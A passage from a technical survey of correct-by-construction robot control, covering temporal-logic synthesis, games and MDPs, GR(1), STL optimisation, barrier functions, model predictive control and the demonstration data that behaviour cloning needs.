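Every path through the product follows moves that the transition system allows, and the automaton component reads exactly the labels on that path. If the path is accepting, its labels satisfy the formula, so a controller taken from the product is correct.

Conversely, the search is complete, meaning that it finds a satisfying run if one exists. A satisfying run gives an accepting path through the product. Because the product has finitely many states, this path must visit some accepting state infinitely often. The stretch between two visits is a cycle, which forms a lasso together with the path leading to it. If a full search finds no lasso, no controller can satisfy the formula in this model.

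Cloning has no equivalent of this second result. A clone may fail because of too few demonstrations, the wrong policy class or an impossible task, and the designer cannot tell which from the failure alone. When a complete solver fails, the task is impossible as modelled. Both results hold only for the model.

### An environment that can work against the robot

In a transition system, each action has one outcome. But a person might push the robot, or a door might close, and the designer may want a controller that works even then. The model then lists several possible outcomes for an action, and the solver treats the choice among them as an opponent's move. Synthesis becomes a two-player game on the product. The robot wins a run if the run satisfies the formula, and a strategy is winning if it wins against every choice the opponent can make.

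Suppose a person can push the robot from the corridor back to the junction once per run. If this happens, a robot that replays the six moves ends up in the corridor, one cell short of the charger, while a robot that follows the table observes that it is at the junction and dry, moves right again and charges. Yin and colleagues say that a controller for such a model must use feedback and generally needs memory.

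The backward search is the same as before, except that a state now counts as winning only if the robot has a move whose possible outcomes are all winning. On the slippery floor, an upward move from the start or the water may slide sideways. The search still adds the charger, the corridor, the junction and the carpet, six product states in all. It cannot add the water, because the only useful move there may end in lava, so it never reaches the start.

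For a formula made only of safety rules, the solver starts with all the product states that involve no violation. It deletes each state where the opponent can respond to any move the robot makes by forcing it out of the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining states form the winning region. On the slippery floor, the solver deletes the start in the first round, because every move from there may end in lava. It deletes the water in the second round, because moving down no longer leads to a safe state. The junction, carpet, corridor and charger remain here too.

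Solvers for games and random outcomes generally use deterministic automata. A Büchi automaton may be non-deterministic, meaning it can have several possible next states for the same label and accepts if some sequence of choices works. For FG carpet, "from some point on, stay on the carpet", the choice is when to treat that point as reached. If the robot controls everything, the search can make the right choice along with the moves. If an opponent can still push the robot off the carpet, a choice made now may turn out wrong. Deterministic automata avoid such choices, but they can be much larger, and some have more elaborate acceptance conditions.

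### Realisable specifications, and what a solver returns when there is no controller

In synthesis, a specification is realisable if some controller satisfies it whatever the modelled environment does. The formula φ is realisable on the ordinary grid but not on the slippery one. This differs from realisability in the theory of cloning, which meant that the policy class contains the expert's policy.

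Whether a specification is realisable depends on whether the system or the environment controls each fact. Křetínský and colleagues use the formula G(r ↔ X g), in which r is a request and g is a grant. They describe an environment that sends requests and a system that grants each one a step later, which the system can do by remembering the last request. But they print the two lists of facts the wrong way round, so that the system controls r and the environment controls g. This makes the specification unrealisable, because the environment can always choose the wrong g. A solver would report this correctly, and a designer might then spend a long time looking for the mistake in the formula instead of the lists.

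When no controller can satisfy the formula, a good solver also returns a winning strategy for the environment, which shows why. On the slippery floor, that strategy is to slide the robot into lava on its first upward move. Křetínský and colleagues' solver can output such a counter-strategy as a state machine or a circuit, the same formats it uses for controllers. The designer can run the counter-strategy against any proposed controller to see how that controller violates the formula.

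Tumova and colleagues list several ways to handle an unrealisable formula. The designer can weaken it until it is realisable, look for the controller that violates it least, add an assumption about the environment, or give the robot a new skill. On the grid, one could fit better wheels or assume that the floor is dry, though that assumption makes the specification realisable without making the robot any safer.

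### Random outcomes

A slip that happens once in a hundred moves is a random event, not an opponent's move. If the designer knows the probabilities of such events, the model becomes a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action gives a probability distribution over next states. The solver then looks for the controller with the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

The calculation again runs backward through the product. Whether wet or dry, the robot can reach the goal from the junction with probability 1. In the water, an upward move succeeds with probability 0.99, so that state has value 0.99. The start has value 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so the maximal satisfaction probability is 98.01 per cent, which agrees with the violation probability of 1.99 per cent for this floor. In general, the value of a state is the highest expected value of the next state over all available actions.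 For tasks that never end, the solver first finds groups of states in which the robot can stay forever while continuing to pass through accepting states, and then maximises the probability of reaching one of these groups.

Treating chance as an opponent can give a very different answer. Suppose the floor is dry, but one in ten moves from the corridor to the charger fails and leaves the robot where it was. In the game, the opponent can make every attempt fail, so φ is unrealisable. In the MDP, the probability of k failures in a row is 0.1^k, so the robot eventually charges with probability 1. If the deadline is eight moves, the robot has time for three attempts, so it misses the deadline in one run in a thousand.

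The game requires less knowledge because the designer only has to list what can happen. Its guarantee holds even if the probabilities are wrong, but it may rule out tasks that a robot could do well. The MDP's answer is only as accurate as its probabilities. Both methods require the robot to identify its current product state. Yin and colleagues discuss controllers that only partially observe the state, and Tumova and colleagues describe the version with both random outcomes and partial observation as especially demanding to compute.

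### What synthesis costs

The search takes little computation relative to the size of the product, at least for a deterministic model, because the solver needs to look at each transition only a small number of times. But the product can be very large. In the worst case, a formula of length n requires a Büchi automaton with a number of states exponential in n, or a deterministic automaton with a doubly exponential number. With n = 5, 2^n is 32 and 2^(2^n) is about 4.3 billion. Tumova and colleagues note that Büchi automata are usually much smaller in practice, and φ needs only four states.

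Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1989 that LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, as *Natural Synthesis* (2026) recounts. It is therefore among the hardest problems solvable in doubly exponential time, and any algorithm for it needs that much time on some formulas.

The model also grows, because each independent yes-or-no fact about the world doubles the number of states. If the grid had ten doors that could each be open or closed, the product would have 48 × 2^10 = 49,152 states. With thirty doors, it would have about 52 billion.

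Solvers have several ways to avoid listing all these states. Some store sets of states as binary decision diagrams, a compact representation of true-or-false functions. Křetínský and colleagues build the automaton piece by piece and check after each extension whether the part built so far is enough to determine who wins the game. They use a machine-learning model to suggest which part to build next. A bad suggestion slows the synthesis but cannot produce a wrong controller, because the game solver still has to find a winning strategy.

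Planners for robots can also search a growing sample of the product, or plan a few steps ahead and then replan. According to Tumova and colleagues, these planners often offer only a weaker form of completeness. Yin and colleagues warn that a planner that looks only a few steps ahead can lead the robot into a state from which no feasible plan exists, a problem that the full backward search prevents.

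### Cheaper fragments of the logic

A designer can also restrict the formulas. In co-safe LTL, negation applies only to single facts, and the operator G is not allowed. Every run that satisfies such a formula does so after finitely many steps, whatever happens later. A deterministic finite automaton can recognise that moment, and the search needs no cycles. φ contains G, but since a run on the grid ends at the charger, the designer can rewrite it as

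(¬lava ∧ (water → (¬charger U carpet))) U charger

This is co-safe, because the implication only negates the single fact "water".

Finite-trace LTL uses the same operators as LTL, but on runs that end, so G means "at every step until the end of the run". It suits most robot tasks, and φ needs no rewriting. Synthesis still takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, but solvers can use ordinary finite automata, which are easier to make deterministic and to shrink.

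The most common fragment for reactive robots is GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1. A GR(1) specification is an implication from assumptions about the environment to guarantees about the system. Each side may contain conditions on the initial state, safety rules that relate one step to the next, and goals of the form GF. On the grid, the designer would add a "wet" variable, with rules that switch it on in the water, switch it off on the carpet, and forbid charging while it is on. F charger becomes GF charger, which is equivalent for a robot that stays at the charger. Because the designer has written the memory by hand as the "wet" variable, the solver does not have to build an automaton.

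*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* states that the complexity of GR(1) synthesis is polynomial in the size of the game. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) instead counts preimage computations, each of which is one round of the backward search, and reports that their number grows only quadratically. However, a game with n yes-or-no variables can have up to 2^n states, so Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, describe GR(1) synthesis as singly exponential, compared with doubly exponential for full LTL.

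### Satisfying the formula without doing the task

Because a GR(1) specification is an implication, a controller can satisfy it by making the assumption false. Suppose a door separates the junction from the corridor, and the robot may now wait in place. The designer assumes that the door eventually opens and stays open, but a sensor prevents it from opening while the robot is at the junction. The intended controller dries the robot, waits on the carpet until the door opens, and then goes through. Another controller parks the robot at the junction forever. The door then never opens, so the assumption is false and the controller satisfies the specification, even though the robot never charges.

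The solver in Conner and colleagues' study, slugs, uses a stricter reading that closes part of this gap. The system must obey its safety rules for as long as the environment has obeyed its own, even if the environment later fails to provide something like an open door. The parked robot therefore still has to avoid lava, but the designer loses the guarantee of progress.

Conner and colleagues found this kind of failure in practice. They synthesised supervisors that decide what a robot does next when an action, such as planning a path, succeeds or fails. They tested them on an extended coffee-maker example, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated mobile manipulator and a quadcopter, which they also flew. When they wrote the assumptions about retried actions in one particular way, the solver could return strategies that met the specification but entered cycles from which the robot could never reach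 its goal. They now check every strategy for such cycles, and for deadlocks, before it can run on a robot. Their results are a good reason to read "correct by construction" narrowly, because synthesis guarantees only that the strategy satisfies the formula, which may not fully capture the task the designer wanted.

### How well solvers perform

SYNTCOMP, the annual competition for synthesis tools, provides the largest common test. Its LTL benchmarks are formulas with inputs and outputs, and the tools produce circuits or state machines. Křetínský and colleagues ran four tools on the 1,585 benchmarks of 2025, with 30 minutes for each. All four solved 924 of them in under 10 seconds, and none solved 128. The counts for three of the tools were:

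| Tool | Decided whether a controller exists | Built a state machine | Built a circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,391 | 1,375 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,314 | 1,330 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,204 | 1,213 |

SemML's developers ran this comparison themselves. *Natural Synthesis* reports that in the 2025 competition, ltlsynt came first with 1,297 solved benchmarks and an earlier version of SemML came second with 1,295. Křetínský and colleagues attribute the second place to a crash that was easy to fix.

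The distribution of times matters more to a designer than the ranking. Well over half of the benchmarks take seconds, no tool solves about one in twelve, and only a few hundred fall in between. A small change can turn a specification that takes seconds into one that no tool solves. One benchmark specifies a circuit that signals only after all of 27 clients have reported since the last signal. The controller has to remember which clients have reported, which takes 27 bits in a circuit but about 134 million states in a state machine. *Natural Synthesis* reports that the best conventional tools could solve only 19 of 57 such families of specifications, each taken at the largest size in the competition.

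GR(1) synthesis problems are easier to solve. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026) reports that its tool completed every benchmark, including lift controllers and schedulers, within an hour and 5 GB of memory. For robots, synthesis time also depends on how the designer encodes the facts. Conner and colleagues compared encoding the running action as a single numbered variable with using a separate yes-or-no variable for each action. The numbered variable usually made synthesis faster, but using fewer variables did not reliably make the controller smaller.

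Large language models now solve more of the competition's benchmarks than the conventional tools do. In *Natural Synthesis*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a circuit in a hardware description language, and a model checker, which examines every possible execution, tested it against the formula. If the check failed, GPT-5.5 received the failing execution and tried again. It solved 1,392 of 1,586 benchmarks at the first attempt and 1,467 after two rounds of corrections. The conventional tools ran under different time and hardware limits, so the counts do not measure efficiency.

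The guarantee in that experiment comes entirely from the model checker, so a circuit that passes is as trustworthy as one from a conventional solver. To show that a specification is unrealisable, the language model has to produce a winning strategy for the environment, which the checker also tests. But the method is not complete, because when GPT-5.5 fails, a controller may or may not exist. The automata-based search would determine whether one exists, given enough time and memory.

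## Synthesis for continuous motion and where its guarantee ends

On the grid, each move takes the robot from the middle of one cell to the middle of the next. A real robot's position and speed vary continuously, and it needs time and room to stop. A designer can divide the continuous space of positions and speeds into finitely many regions and search them as before. Alternatively, the designer can leave the space undivided and compute the motion by numerical optimisation or with a feedback rule.

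### Dividing the space into regions

A finite abstraction is a transition system whose states stand for regions of the continuous space. The simplest way to build one is to group neighbouring points that have the same labels. Tumova and colleagues do this for their office robot, assuming it can drive freely from one region into the next. A lower-level controller then has to carry out each transition. For polygonal floor plans, Yin and colleagues describe algorithms that divide the floor into triangles and assign a velocity to each point in a triangle, so that the robot leaves through the chosen edge wherever it starts.

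A controller that is correct for the abstraction is correct for the robot only if the robot can carry out each transition from every point of the region where the transition starts. If a robot driving right from the carpet may be going too fast to stop at the junction, the abstraction must list the corridor as a second possible outcome or include speed in its states. Control theorists call this kind of match between abstraction and robot a simulation relation. If the abstraction also lists outcomes that the robot never produces, a controller found in it is still correct, but a failed search no longer proves that the task is impossible.

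The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 intervals per dimension, a robot's position on a floor requires 10,000 regions, and its position and velocity together require 100 million. A flying robot with three coordinates and three velocities requires a trillion, and the solver then multiplies that by the number of states in the automaton. Formulas in signal temporal logic (STL) usually have no automaton to combine with the abstraction, so for these formulas designers mostly work with the continuous system directly.

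### Mixed-integer optimisation

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables are real numbers and others can only be 0 or 1. Kurtz and Lin (2022), in *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables*, use one to plan for robots with linear dynamics,

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t

where x is the state, u the control, and A and B fixed matrices. The formula must have a finite horizon of T steps. Its basic conditions, and the limits on states and controls, must describe convex regions, which contain the straight line between any two of their points.

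The 0-1 variables handle choices. Take "eventually μ(x) ≥ 0 within the interval I", whose robustness ρ is the maximum of μ(x_t) over I. Tumova and colleagues maximise ρ subject to

ρ ≥ μ(x_t) for every t in I

ρ ≤ μ(x_t) + M(1 − δ_t) for every t in I

Σ δ_t ≥ 1

where each δ_t is 0 or 1 and M is a very large number. Setting δ_t = 1 selects step t as the moment at which the robot meets the condition. At all other steps, M makes the second constraint too loose to matter.

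Suppose a robot must be at least 2 m along a corridor at some step from 0 to 3, so μ is its position minus 2. Its positions at the four steps are 0, 0.9, 1.8 and 2.4 m. If δ_3 = 1 and M = 100, the second constraint gives ρ ≤ 0.4 at step 3 and upper bounds of at least 98 at the other steps. The result is ρ = 0.4, the correct robustness. In a real problem, the solver chooses the positions and the δs together.

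"Always" needs no such variables, since ρ ≤ μ(x_t) has to hold at every step. Avoiding an obstacle does need them, because being outside a rectangle means being to its left, to its right, above it or below it, and the solver must choose one of these at each step.

The usual encoding has one 0-1 variable per basic condition per time step. Kurtz and Lin instead number the alternatives in binary, so choosing among N alternatives takes about log₂ N variables. For "always a and eventually b" over 50 steps, this reduces 100 variables to 6. They prove that the method is correct and complete, like the search on the grid, and also globally optimal, meaning no other plan scores better. All three claims hold for the linear model at its time steps.

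Both encodings were tested on a laptop with a simulated robot on a 15 m by 15 m floor. The robot's state had four dimensions, two for position and two for velocity.

| Task | Steps | Usual encoding | Kurtz and Lin's encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit one of two targets, then a goal | 25 | 0.7 s | 0.6 s |
| | 50 | 749 s | 13 s |
| Reach a goal through narrow passages | 25 | 2.3 s | 5.9 s |
| | 50 | 169 s | 158 s |
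| Visit one target from each of five pairs | 25 | 3.4 s | 17 s |
| | 50 | over 7,500 s | 2,666 s |
| Collect keys before passing doors | 25 | 8.5 s | 8.8 s |
| | 50 | over 7,500 s | 1,392 s |

Doubling the horizon increased solve times from seconds to minutes, or to more than two hours with the usual encoding. The new encoding helped least in the narrow passages, where obstacles are the main difficulty. In the 25-step version, 312 of the 318 variables come from four rectangles, each of which needs three variables at each of 26 time points.

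Some newer methods avoid part of this search. One divides free space into convex sets and looks for a shortest path through them. Tumova and colleagues explain that the solver can often let the 0-1 variables take fractional values, solve the easier problem and round the result with little loss. The exact method is still useful for comparison, and *Fast and Robust Temporal Logic Planning via ADMM-based Trajectory Optimization* (2026) uses a mixed-integer program as its globally optimal baseline.

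### Smooth approximations

A solver that follows gradients can handle curved dynamics and many more dimensions, but the minimum and maximum in the definition of robustness have kinks where the gradient jumps. A designer can replace them with smooth functions. For the maximum, Tumova and colleagues use a weighted average,

Σ μ_t exp(ημ_t) / Σ exp(ημ_t)

in which larger values of μ get more weight, and increasingly so as η grows. An average never exceeds the largest value, so this score never overstates the maximum. For the robot in the corridor, whose true robustness is 0.4, it gives −0.07 with η = 1 and 0.399 with η = 10. A low η can therefore make a good plan look like a violation. A high one brings back the sharp bends that the solver was meant to avoid.

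The minimum needs a different formula, because an average is never below the smallest value and could hide a violation. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic*, use

−ln Σ exp(−h_i)

which never exceeds the smallest h_i. This too can be pessimistic. Two conditions that each hold with a margin of 0.2 get a joint score of −0.49.

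When both approximations are conservative, a positive score proves that the plan satisfies the formula in the model. But the solver finds only a local optimum, a plan that no small change improves, so it can fail even when the task is possible. For example, if the initial guess passes an obstacle on the left but only a path on the right meets the deadline, small changes would have to move the path through the obstacle, and the solver may never find the path on the right.

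The initial guess therefore matters greatly, and Tumova and colleagues note that it often has to satisfy the formula already. *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) removes the approximation error but still relies on a gradient-based solver. In its benchmarks, the initial guesses came from 25-step mixed-integer solutions, stretched to fit other horizons. Kurtz and Lin observe that gradient-based methods cope well with long horizons but often struggle with complex specifications.

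### Control barrier functions

The two optimisation methods produce a planned path. A control barrier function instead gives a rule that limits the robot's control at every moment. The designer chooses a function h(x) that is zero or positive exactly in the safe states, and requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some positive constant α. The closer the robot gets to the boundary, the more slowly h may fall, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. A robot that starts in the safe set and always meets this condition stays there.

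Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person who is standing still. If d is the distance between them in metres, h = d − 0.5 and α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at no more than d − 0.5 metres per second. It may therefore approach at 1 m/s from 1.5 m away and at 0.2 m/s from 0.7 m, but it may come no closer than 0.5 m. At each moment, a small optimisation finds the permitted control closest to the one the robot would otherwise use. Engineers can also correct a learned policy this way.

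For "eventually", the safe set shrinks over time. Suppose a robot 6 m from its charger must come within 1 m of it in 10 seconds. The designer can use

h(x, t) = 6 − 0.5t − distance to the charger

which requires the robot to be within 6 m at the start, 3.5 m after five seconds and 1 m after ten. Staying in the shrinking set brings it to the charger on time. A smooth minimum joins several such functions into one.

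If a valid function exists and the controller enforces its condition exactly, the run satisfies the formula. This takes little computation because it involves no search over combinations. Finding a valid function is hard, though, when the robot's controls are limited. The robot in the example with the person can change its speed instantly. A robot that can only brake at 0.5 m/s² needs a metre to stop from 1 m/s, so h has to include speed as well as distance. Tumova and colleagues call designing such functions for limited controls an open problem.

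Standard barrier functions also cover only part of STL. A choice such as "reach charger A or charger B" makes h non-differentiable at some points, and fixing the choice in advance may commit the robot to the charger it cannot reach. Yin and colleagues warn that for complex tasks the approach may find no solution even when one exists.

### Replanning as the robot moves

A robot following a plan computed in advance cannot respond to a gust of wind or a person in the way. In receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, the robot plans several steps ahead, applies only the first control, observes where it ends up, and plans again. Any of the three planning methods can supply the plan, and a barrier condition can be one of the constraints on it.

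The robot has to finish each plan before it needs the next control input. *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control* (2015) concluded that the exponential complexity of mixed-integer programs restricts real-time use to small systems. Shortening the planning horizon saves time, but the robot can then reach a state from which it can no longer satisfy the specification.

A robot that can brake at up to 0.5 m/s² and plans one second ahead is driving towards a wall at 1 m/s. When the wall is 0.9 m away, the planner still finds an acceptable plan, because full braking takes the robot only 0.75 m in the next second. But at the end of that second, the robot is still moving at 0.5 m/s and needs 0.25 m to stop, with only 0.15 m left. No feasible plan remains, although every earlier plan was free of collisions.

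The designer can prevent this by requiring every plan to end in a state from which the robot can continue safely, such as standing still. For a general formula, the set of such states corresponds to the winning region of a game, and computing it can take a lot of computation. Yin and colleagues describe recent work that computes the feasible sets before the run starts. Another option is to plan to the last deadline each time, which takes more computation at every step. Even then, a disturbance the plan did not allow for can push the robot out of the feasible set.

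### A recent test of planning with barrier functions

Zhao and colleagues combined replanning with barrier functions. Their method builds on model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which adds random changes to the current control sequence, simulates each variant and averages the variants, giving more weight to those that perform better. They penalise variants that break the barrier condition, then move the averaged control to the nearest control that satisfies a linear approximation of the condition.

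They simulated a Mars rover in four cases, each lasting 10 seconds with a new control every hundredth of a second. The state had two dimensions in cases A to C and four in case D, where the rover had to avoid 13 circular obstacles and be near the centre between seconds 9 and 10. The results below are from 20 trials per case with limited controls. Each entry gives the share of runs that satisfied the formula and the average computing time per run.

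| Method | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI with STL barrier functions | 100%, 5 s | 100%, 9 s | 100%, 9 s | 100%, 18 s |
| MPPI with fixed penalties | 100%, 1 s | 100%, 3 s | 0%, 3 s | 0%, 6 s |
| MPPI for reaching and avoiding | 100%, 6 s | 100%, 7 s | 0%, 7 s | 25%, 17 s |
| MPPI with robustness as a cost | 100%, 190 s | 95%, 91 s | 90%, 91 s | 55%, 1,060 s |
| MPPI with a penalty for violations | 100%, 191 s | 80%, 91 s | 85%, 91 s | 60%, 1,058 s |

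Cases B and C use the same formula, but in case C the cost function draws the rover towards a distant goal that conflicts with the formula. The two fast baselines followed the cost function and broke the formula every time. The two slow baselines compute robustness, so they have to simulate every variant to the end of the mission. Zhao and colleagues switched off a pre-planning stage in one slow baseline and a tuning procedure in the other, which may have made both look worse than they are.

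The 100 per cent rate in case A covers only the 19 trials that finished. In the other trial, the planner reported that no control satisfied its constraints and stopped. Stopping is better than acting unsafely, but the rover did not complete its task. Even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a violation probability of up to about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

In case D, computing the controls took longer than the 10-second mission itself. Planning five seconds of flight for a simulated quadcopter took 15 seconds. All 50 quadcopter runs satisfied the formula, but the researchers moved the quadcopter along the planned points by updating its position in the simulator, so the test provides little evidence about whether a real quadcopter could follow the plan.

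The method has a theorem, but it applies to a controller that enforces the exact barrier condition, and the planner enforces the linear approximation. Zhao and colleagues show how to close this gap by tightening the constraint by

(L/2)Δ²

where Δ is the largest distance the state can move in one step and L measures how fast the gradient of h can change. They acknowledge that this makes the planner slower and more conservative, and that L is hard to compute. In case A, the price would be prohibitive. The controls can move the rover about 7 units in one step from the origin, and L is at least about 2, so the margin would be about 50 or more. Since h never exceeds 9 there, and the best control adds only about 10 to it in the linear approximation, no control would pass.

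### Three conditions behind every synthesis guarantee

A correct solver proves that the runs of a model satisfy a formula. The proof also holds for the real robot if the model covers everything the robot and its surroundings can do, the labelling function labels states correctly, and the formula matches what the designer meant.

Tumova and colleagues describe an experiment in which robots on a platform that imitates weightlessness in two dimensions had to move a floating object to several places by bumping into it. The offline plan satisfied the STL formula under a simple linear model of the impacts. The real impacts differed from the model, and the plan also left out disturbances, so the robots had to replan during the run to complete the task.

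A model can also leave out what happens between its time steps. Kurtz and Lin's robot can move 1 m along each axis per step, and their constraints apply only at the steps. A plan could therefore satisfy the formula in the model and still cross a wall half a metre thick between two consecutive points. Shorter steps or wider obstacles in the model would prevent this, but shorter steps add more 0-1 variables and wider obstacles may close narrow passages.

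In the grid example, a wrong label can lead the robot to violate φ even when the controller is correct. Suppose the robot misjudges its position by one cell and reports "carpet" when it first reaches the junction. The automaton switches from wet to dry, the controller sends the robot right, and the robot charges while wet. The controller has followed its table exactly, and the logged run satisfies φ. If this error occurs in 5 per cent of runs, the violation probability is at least 5 per cent, regardless of what the solver proved.

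The third condition fails when someone writes ¬G epoxy instead of G ¬epoxy or forgets the drying rule. A solver can't detect such a mistake if the wrong formula is realisable, and people misread temporal formulas often enough for this to matter in practice.

### Allowing for disturbances and doubtful labels

One way to allow for an inaccurate model is to assume a bound on the disturbances and look for a controller that works for every disturbance within it. If a robot can drift by up to 0.1 m, planning to stay 0.6 m from people keeps it at least 0.5 m away. A larger bound rules out more plans. A robot 0.6 m wide in a passage 1 m wide has 0.2 m to spare on each side, so with a drift bound of 0.25 m there is no safe plan through the passage, even if the actual drift never exceeds 0.05 m. If the bound is too small, the guarantee doesn't hold, because the robot can drift further than the plan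 allows for.

For an underwater vehicle, Tumova and colleagues compute the largest set of disturbances under which some controller can still satisfy the formula, instead of guessing the bound. The operator compares this set with the current in the water before deciding whether to launch. The method has to compute a set for every branch of the formula, such as each side of an "or", and it assumes that someone can measure or forecast the current.

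An abstraction can allow for disturbances by listing every region that the robot might reach after each action. Large regions make this method very cautious, because the list must cover the robot's worst position in the region as well as the worst disturbance. Smaller regions reduce the caution, but halving the width of each region multiplies the number of states by 16 in four dimensions and by 4,096 in twelve.

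If the designer knows how likely different disturbances or sensor errors are, a probabilistic version of STL can limit the chance of breaking a condition. Risk-based STL can also use other measures, such as the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Tumova and colleagues apply it to a robot that can locate itself accurately only in well-lit areas. They plan over the robot's belief, which consists of its estimated state and the uncertainty of that estimate. Lower uncertainty raises the robustness score, so the planned path passes through a well-lit area before it approaches obstacles. A formula can also refer to the uncertainty directly, for example by requiring the robot to slow down when the uncertainty is high.

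Planning over beliefs takes more computation, because a four-dimensional state needs four numbers for the estimate and ten for its uncertainty. The designer also has to check whether a probability limit applies to each step or to the whole run. A limit of 1 per cent at each of 50 steps allows a violation probability of 39.5 per cent over the run if the errors are independent, and up to 50 per cent in general. To keep the probability for the whole run within 1 per cent without assuming independence, the designer can set the limit at 0.02 per cent per step, but this may rule out many good plans.

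Uncertain labels require similar choices. Yin and colleagues point out that a model with several possible outcomes can also represent places whose properties the robot doesn't know until it gets there. The solver then looks for a controller that works whichever labels turn out to be true. Each uncertain cell doubles the number of possible maps, and a single uncertain cell on the only route makes the task unrealisable. Planners can instead attach probabilities to the objects on a map and limit the chance of a violation. The robot may then make a detour to look again before it acts. A second look helps less than it seems to if both readings come from the same camera in the same poor light, because an error in the first is then likely to recur in the second.

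## Data, models and human effort each method needs

Cloning needs recordings of an expert, while synthesis needs a model, a labelling function and a formula. A designer without a model can estimate one from samples of the robot's movements, or let the robot learn to satisfy the formula by trial and error. All of these inputs take human work, and researchers have measured this work most thoroughly for demonstrations.

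### How success grows with demonstrations

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) taught a low-cost robot arm to put a green ball into a basket and leave two red ones alone. Two of the four policies, ACT and Diffusion Policy, had no prior training on robot data. The other two, π0.5 and SmolVLA, are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which map camera images and an instruction to robot actions. Their developers had already trained them on large collections of robot recordings. Each entry below gives successes out of trials on the real arm.

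| Policy | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1/40 | 11/40 | 18/40 | 37/40 | 35/40 |
| π0.5 | 16/40 | 28/40 | 27/40 | 30/40 | 29/40 |
| SmolVLA | 2/40 | 4/40 | 21/40 | 14/40 | 15/40 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0/20 | 6/20 | 25/50 | 6/30 | 12/30 |

Earlier training gave π0.5 a large lead when demonstrations were scarce, but with 100 or more, ACT did at least as well. ACT's best result is compatible with a true success rate from 80 to 97 per cent. The curves may also level off because Cowling used the same number of training steps for every amount of data, so each recorded image was used about 17 times less often when training with 200 demonstrations than with 12.

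Other choices mattered as much as the number of demonstrations. In the recordings, the operator waited a median of 2.8 seconds before moving. Diffusion Policy apparently learned to wait too, and in 106 of 110 trials the arm never started. After Cowling cut the pauses from the recordings, the arm never started in 15 of the 150 trials reported in the table. For π0.5, training only a small set of added weights gave 4 successes in 110 trials, whereas training the whole part of the network that produces actions gave 130 in 200 trials.

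The 200 demonstrations contain less than an hour of motion, while the tests took 17 days. Harder tasks take longer to record. *SuperSuit* (2026) reports that recording 410 demonstrations of crate stacking with a remotely operated robot took about 31 hours, or four and a half minutes each. The resulting policy succeeded in 15 of 20 trials. Recording 400 of the demonstrations without the robot would reduce the total to about 13 hours, and a policy trained on such a mixture succeeded in 13 of 20 trials.

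More demonstrations of the same scene help only up to a point. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) draws on more than 40,000 demonstrations, mostly of pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad. Performance in new places with new objects improved roughly as a power law in the number of training environments and objects. With 8 environment-object pairs, performance levelled off at about 400 demonstrations in total, and with 32 pairs at about 1,600.

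The study therefore recommends 32 different environments, each with its own object and 50 demonstrations. Policies trained this way succeeded in 85 to 92.5 per cent of runs on four tasks in eight new environments. For two of those tasks, four people with hand-held grippers collected all the data in one afternoon.

A success rate of 90 per cent is low for a safety rule, and under a power law, raising it further takes far more data. For the mouse task, the fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 would require 1,191 pairs, or almost 60,000 demonstrations at 50 per pair. That is 37 times as many as the 32 pairs used for the policy that scored 0.93. The prediction is only a rough guide to the data needed, because the score includes partial credit for unfinished tasks and the curve is extrapolated far beyond the data used to fit it.

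### Starting from a policy that others have trained

A designer can use fewer demonstrations by adapting a policy that has already learned many other tasks. The TRI LBM Team (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, trained such policies on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations. On five difficult simulated tasks, an adapted policy needed less than 30 per cent of the task-specific data to perform about as well as a policy trained from scratch. In a real breakfast-table task, an adapted policy given 15 per cent of the data outperformed a policy trained from scratch on all of it. The people who ran the real trials did not know which policy they were testing, a precaution few robot studies take.

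Model size also affects how well a policy performs when demonstrations are few. *ScaleVLA* (2026) reports that, with five demonstrations per task on a simulated benchmark, a policy built on a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters had a success rate of 39.4 per cent, compared with 77.4 per cent for one built on a model with 552 billion. The gap generally narrowed as the number of demonstrations grew.

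A policy can be unreliable even after extensive pretraining. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on about 20,000 hours of recordings, equivalent to one person working full-time for ten years at 2,000 hours a year. They then added 130 demonstrations for each of 100 tasks on each type of robot. The policy completed 16.87 per cent of trials on real robots. The best of three competing models, given the same added data, completed 13 per cent.

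The low figure is partly due to the difficulty of the tasks, since the same policy reached 88.56 per cent on a simulated benchmark. Success rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Wu and colleagues, whose company built the model, also found that results kept improving as they increased earlier training from 3,000 to 20,000 hours.

### Why ordinary demonstrations say little about rare hazards

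Suppose a child runs in front of the robot in one out of every thousand ordinary runs. A set of 200 recorded runs then has an 82 per cent chance of containing no such event, and a set of 1,600 still has a 20 per cent chance. A designer would need to record about 50,000 runs to collect 50 examples, the number that the study of scaling laws recommends for each environment. At four and a half minutes each, those runs would take about 3,750 hours.

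Ordinary recordings also contain few recoveries from mistakes, and cleaning the data leaves even fewer. Wu and colleagues told their operators to keep the robot's hand clear of surfaces, recorded 150 runs per task and kept the 130 that ranked best, partly on smoothness. Reviewers also deleted runs that departed from the instructions. These are sensible ways to teach a task, but a run in which the operator swerves to avoid a collision would probably rank low.

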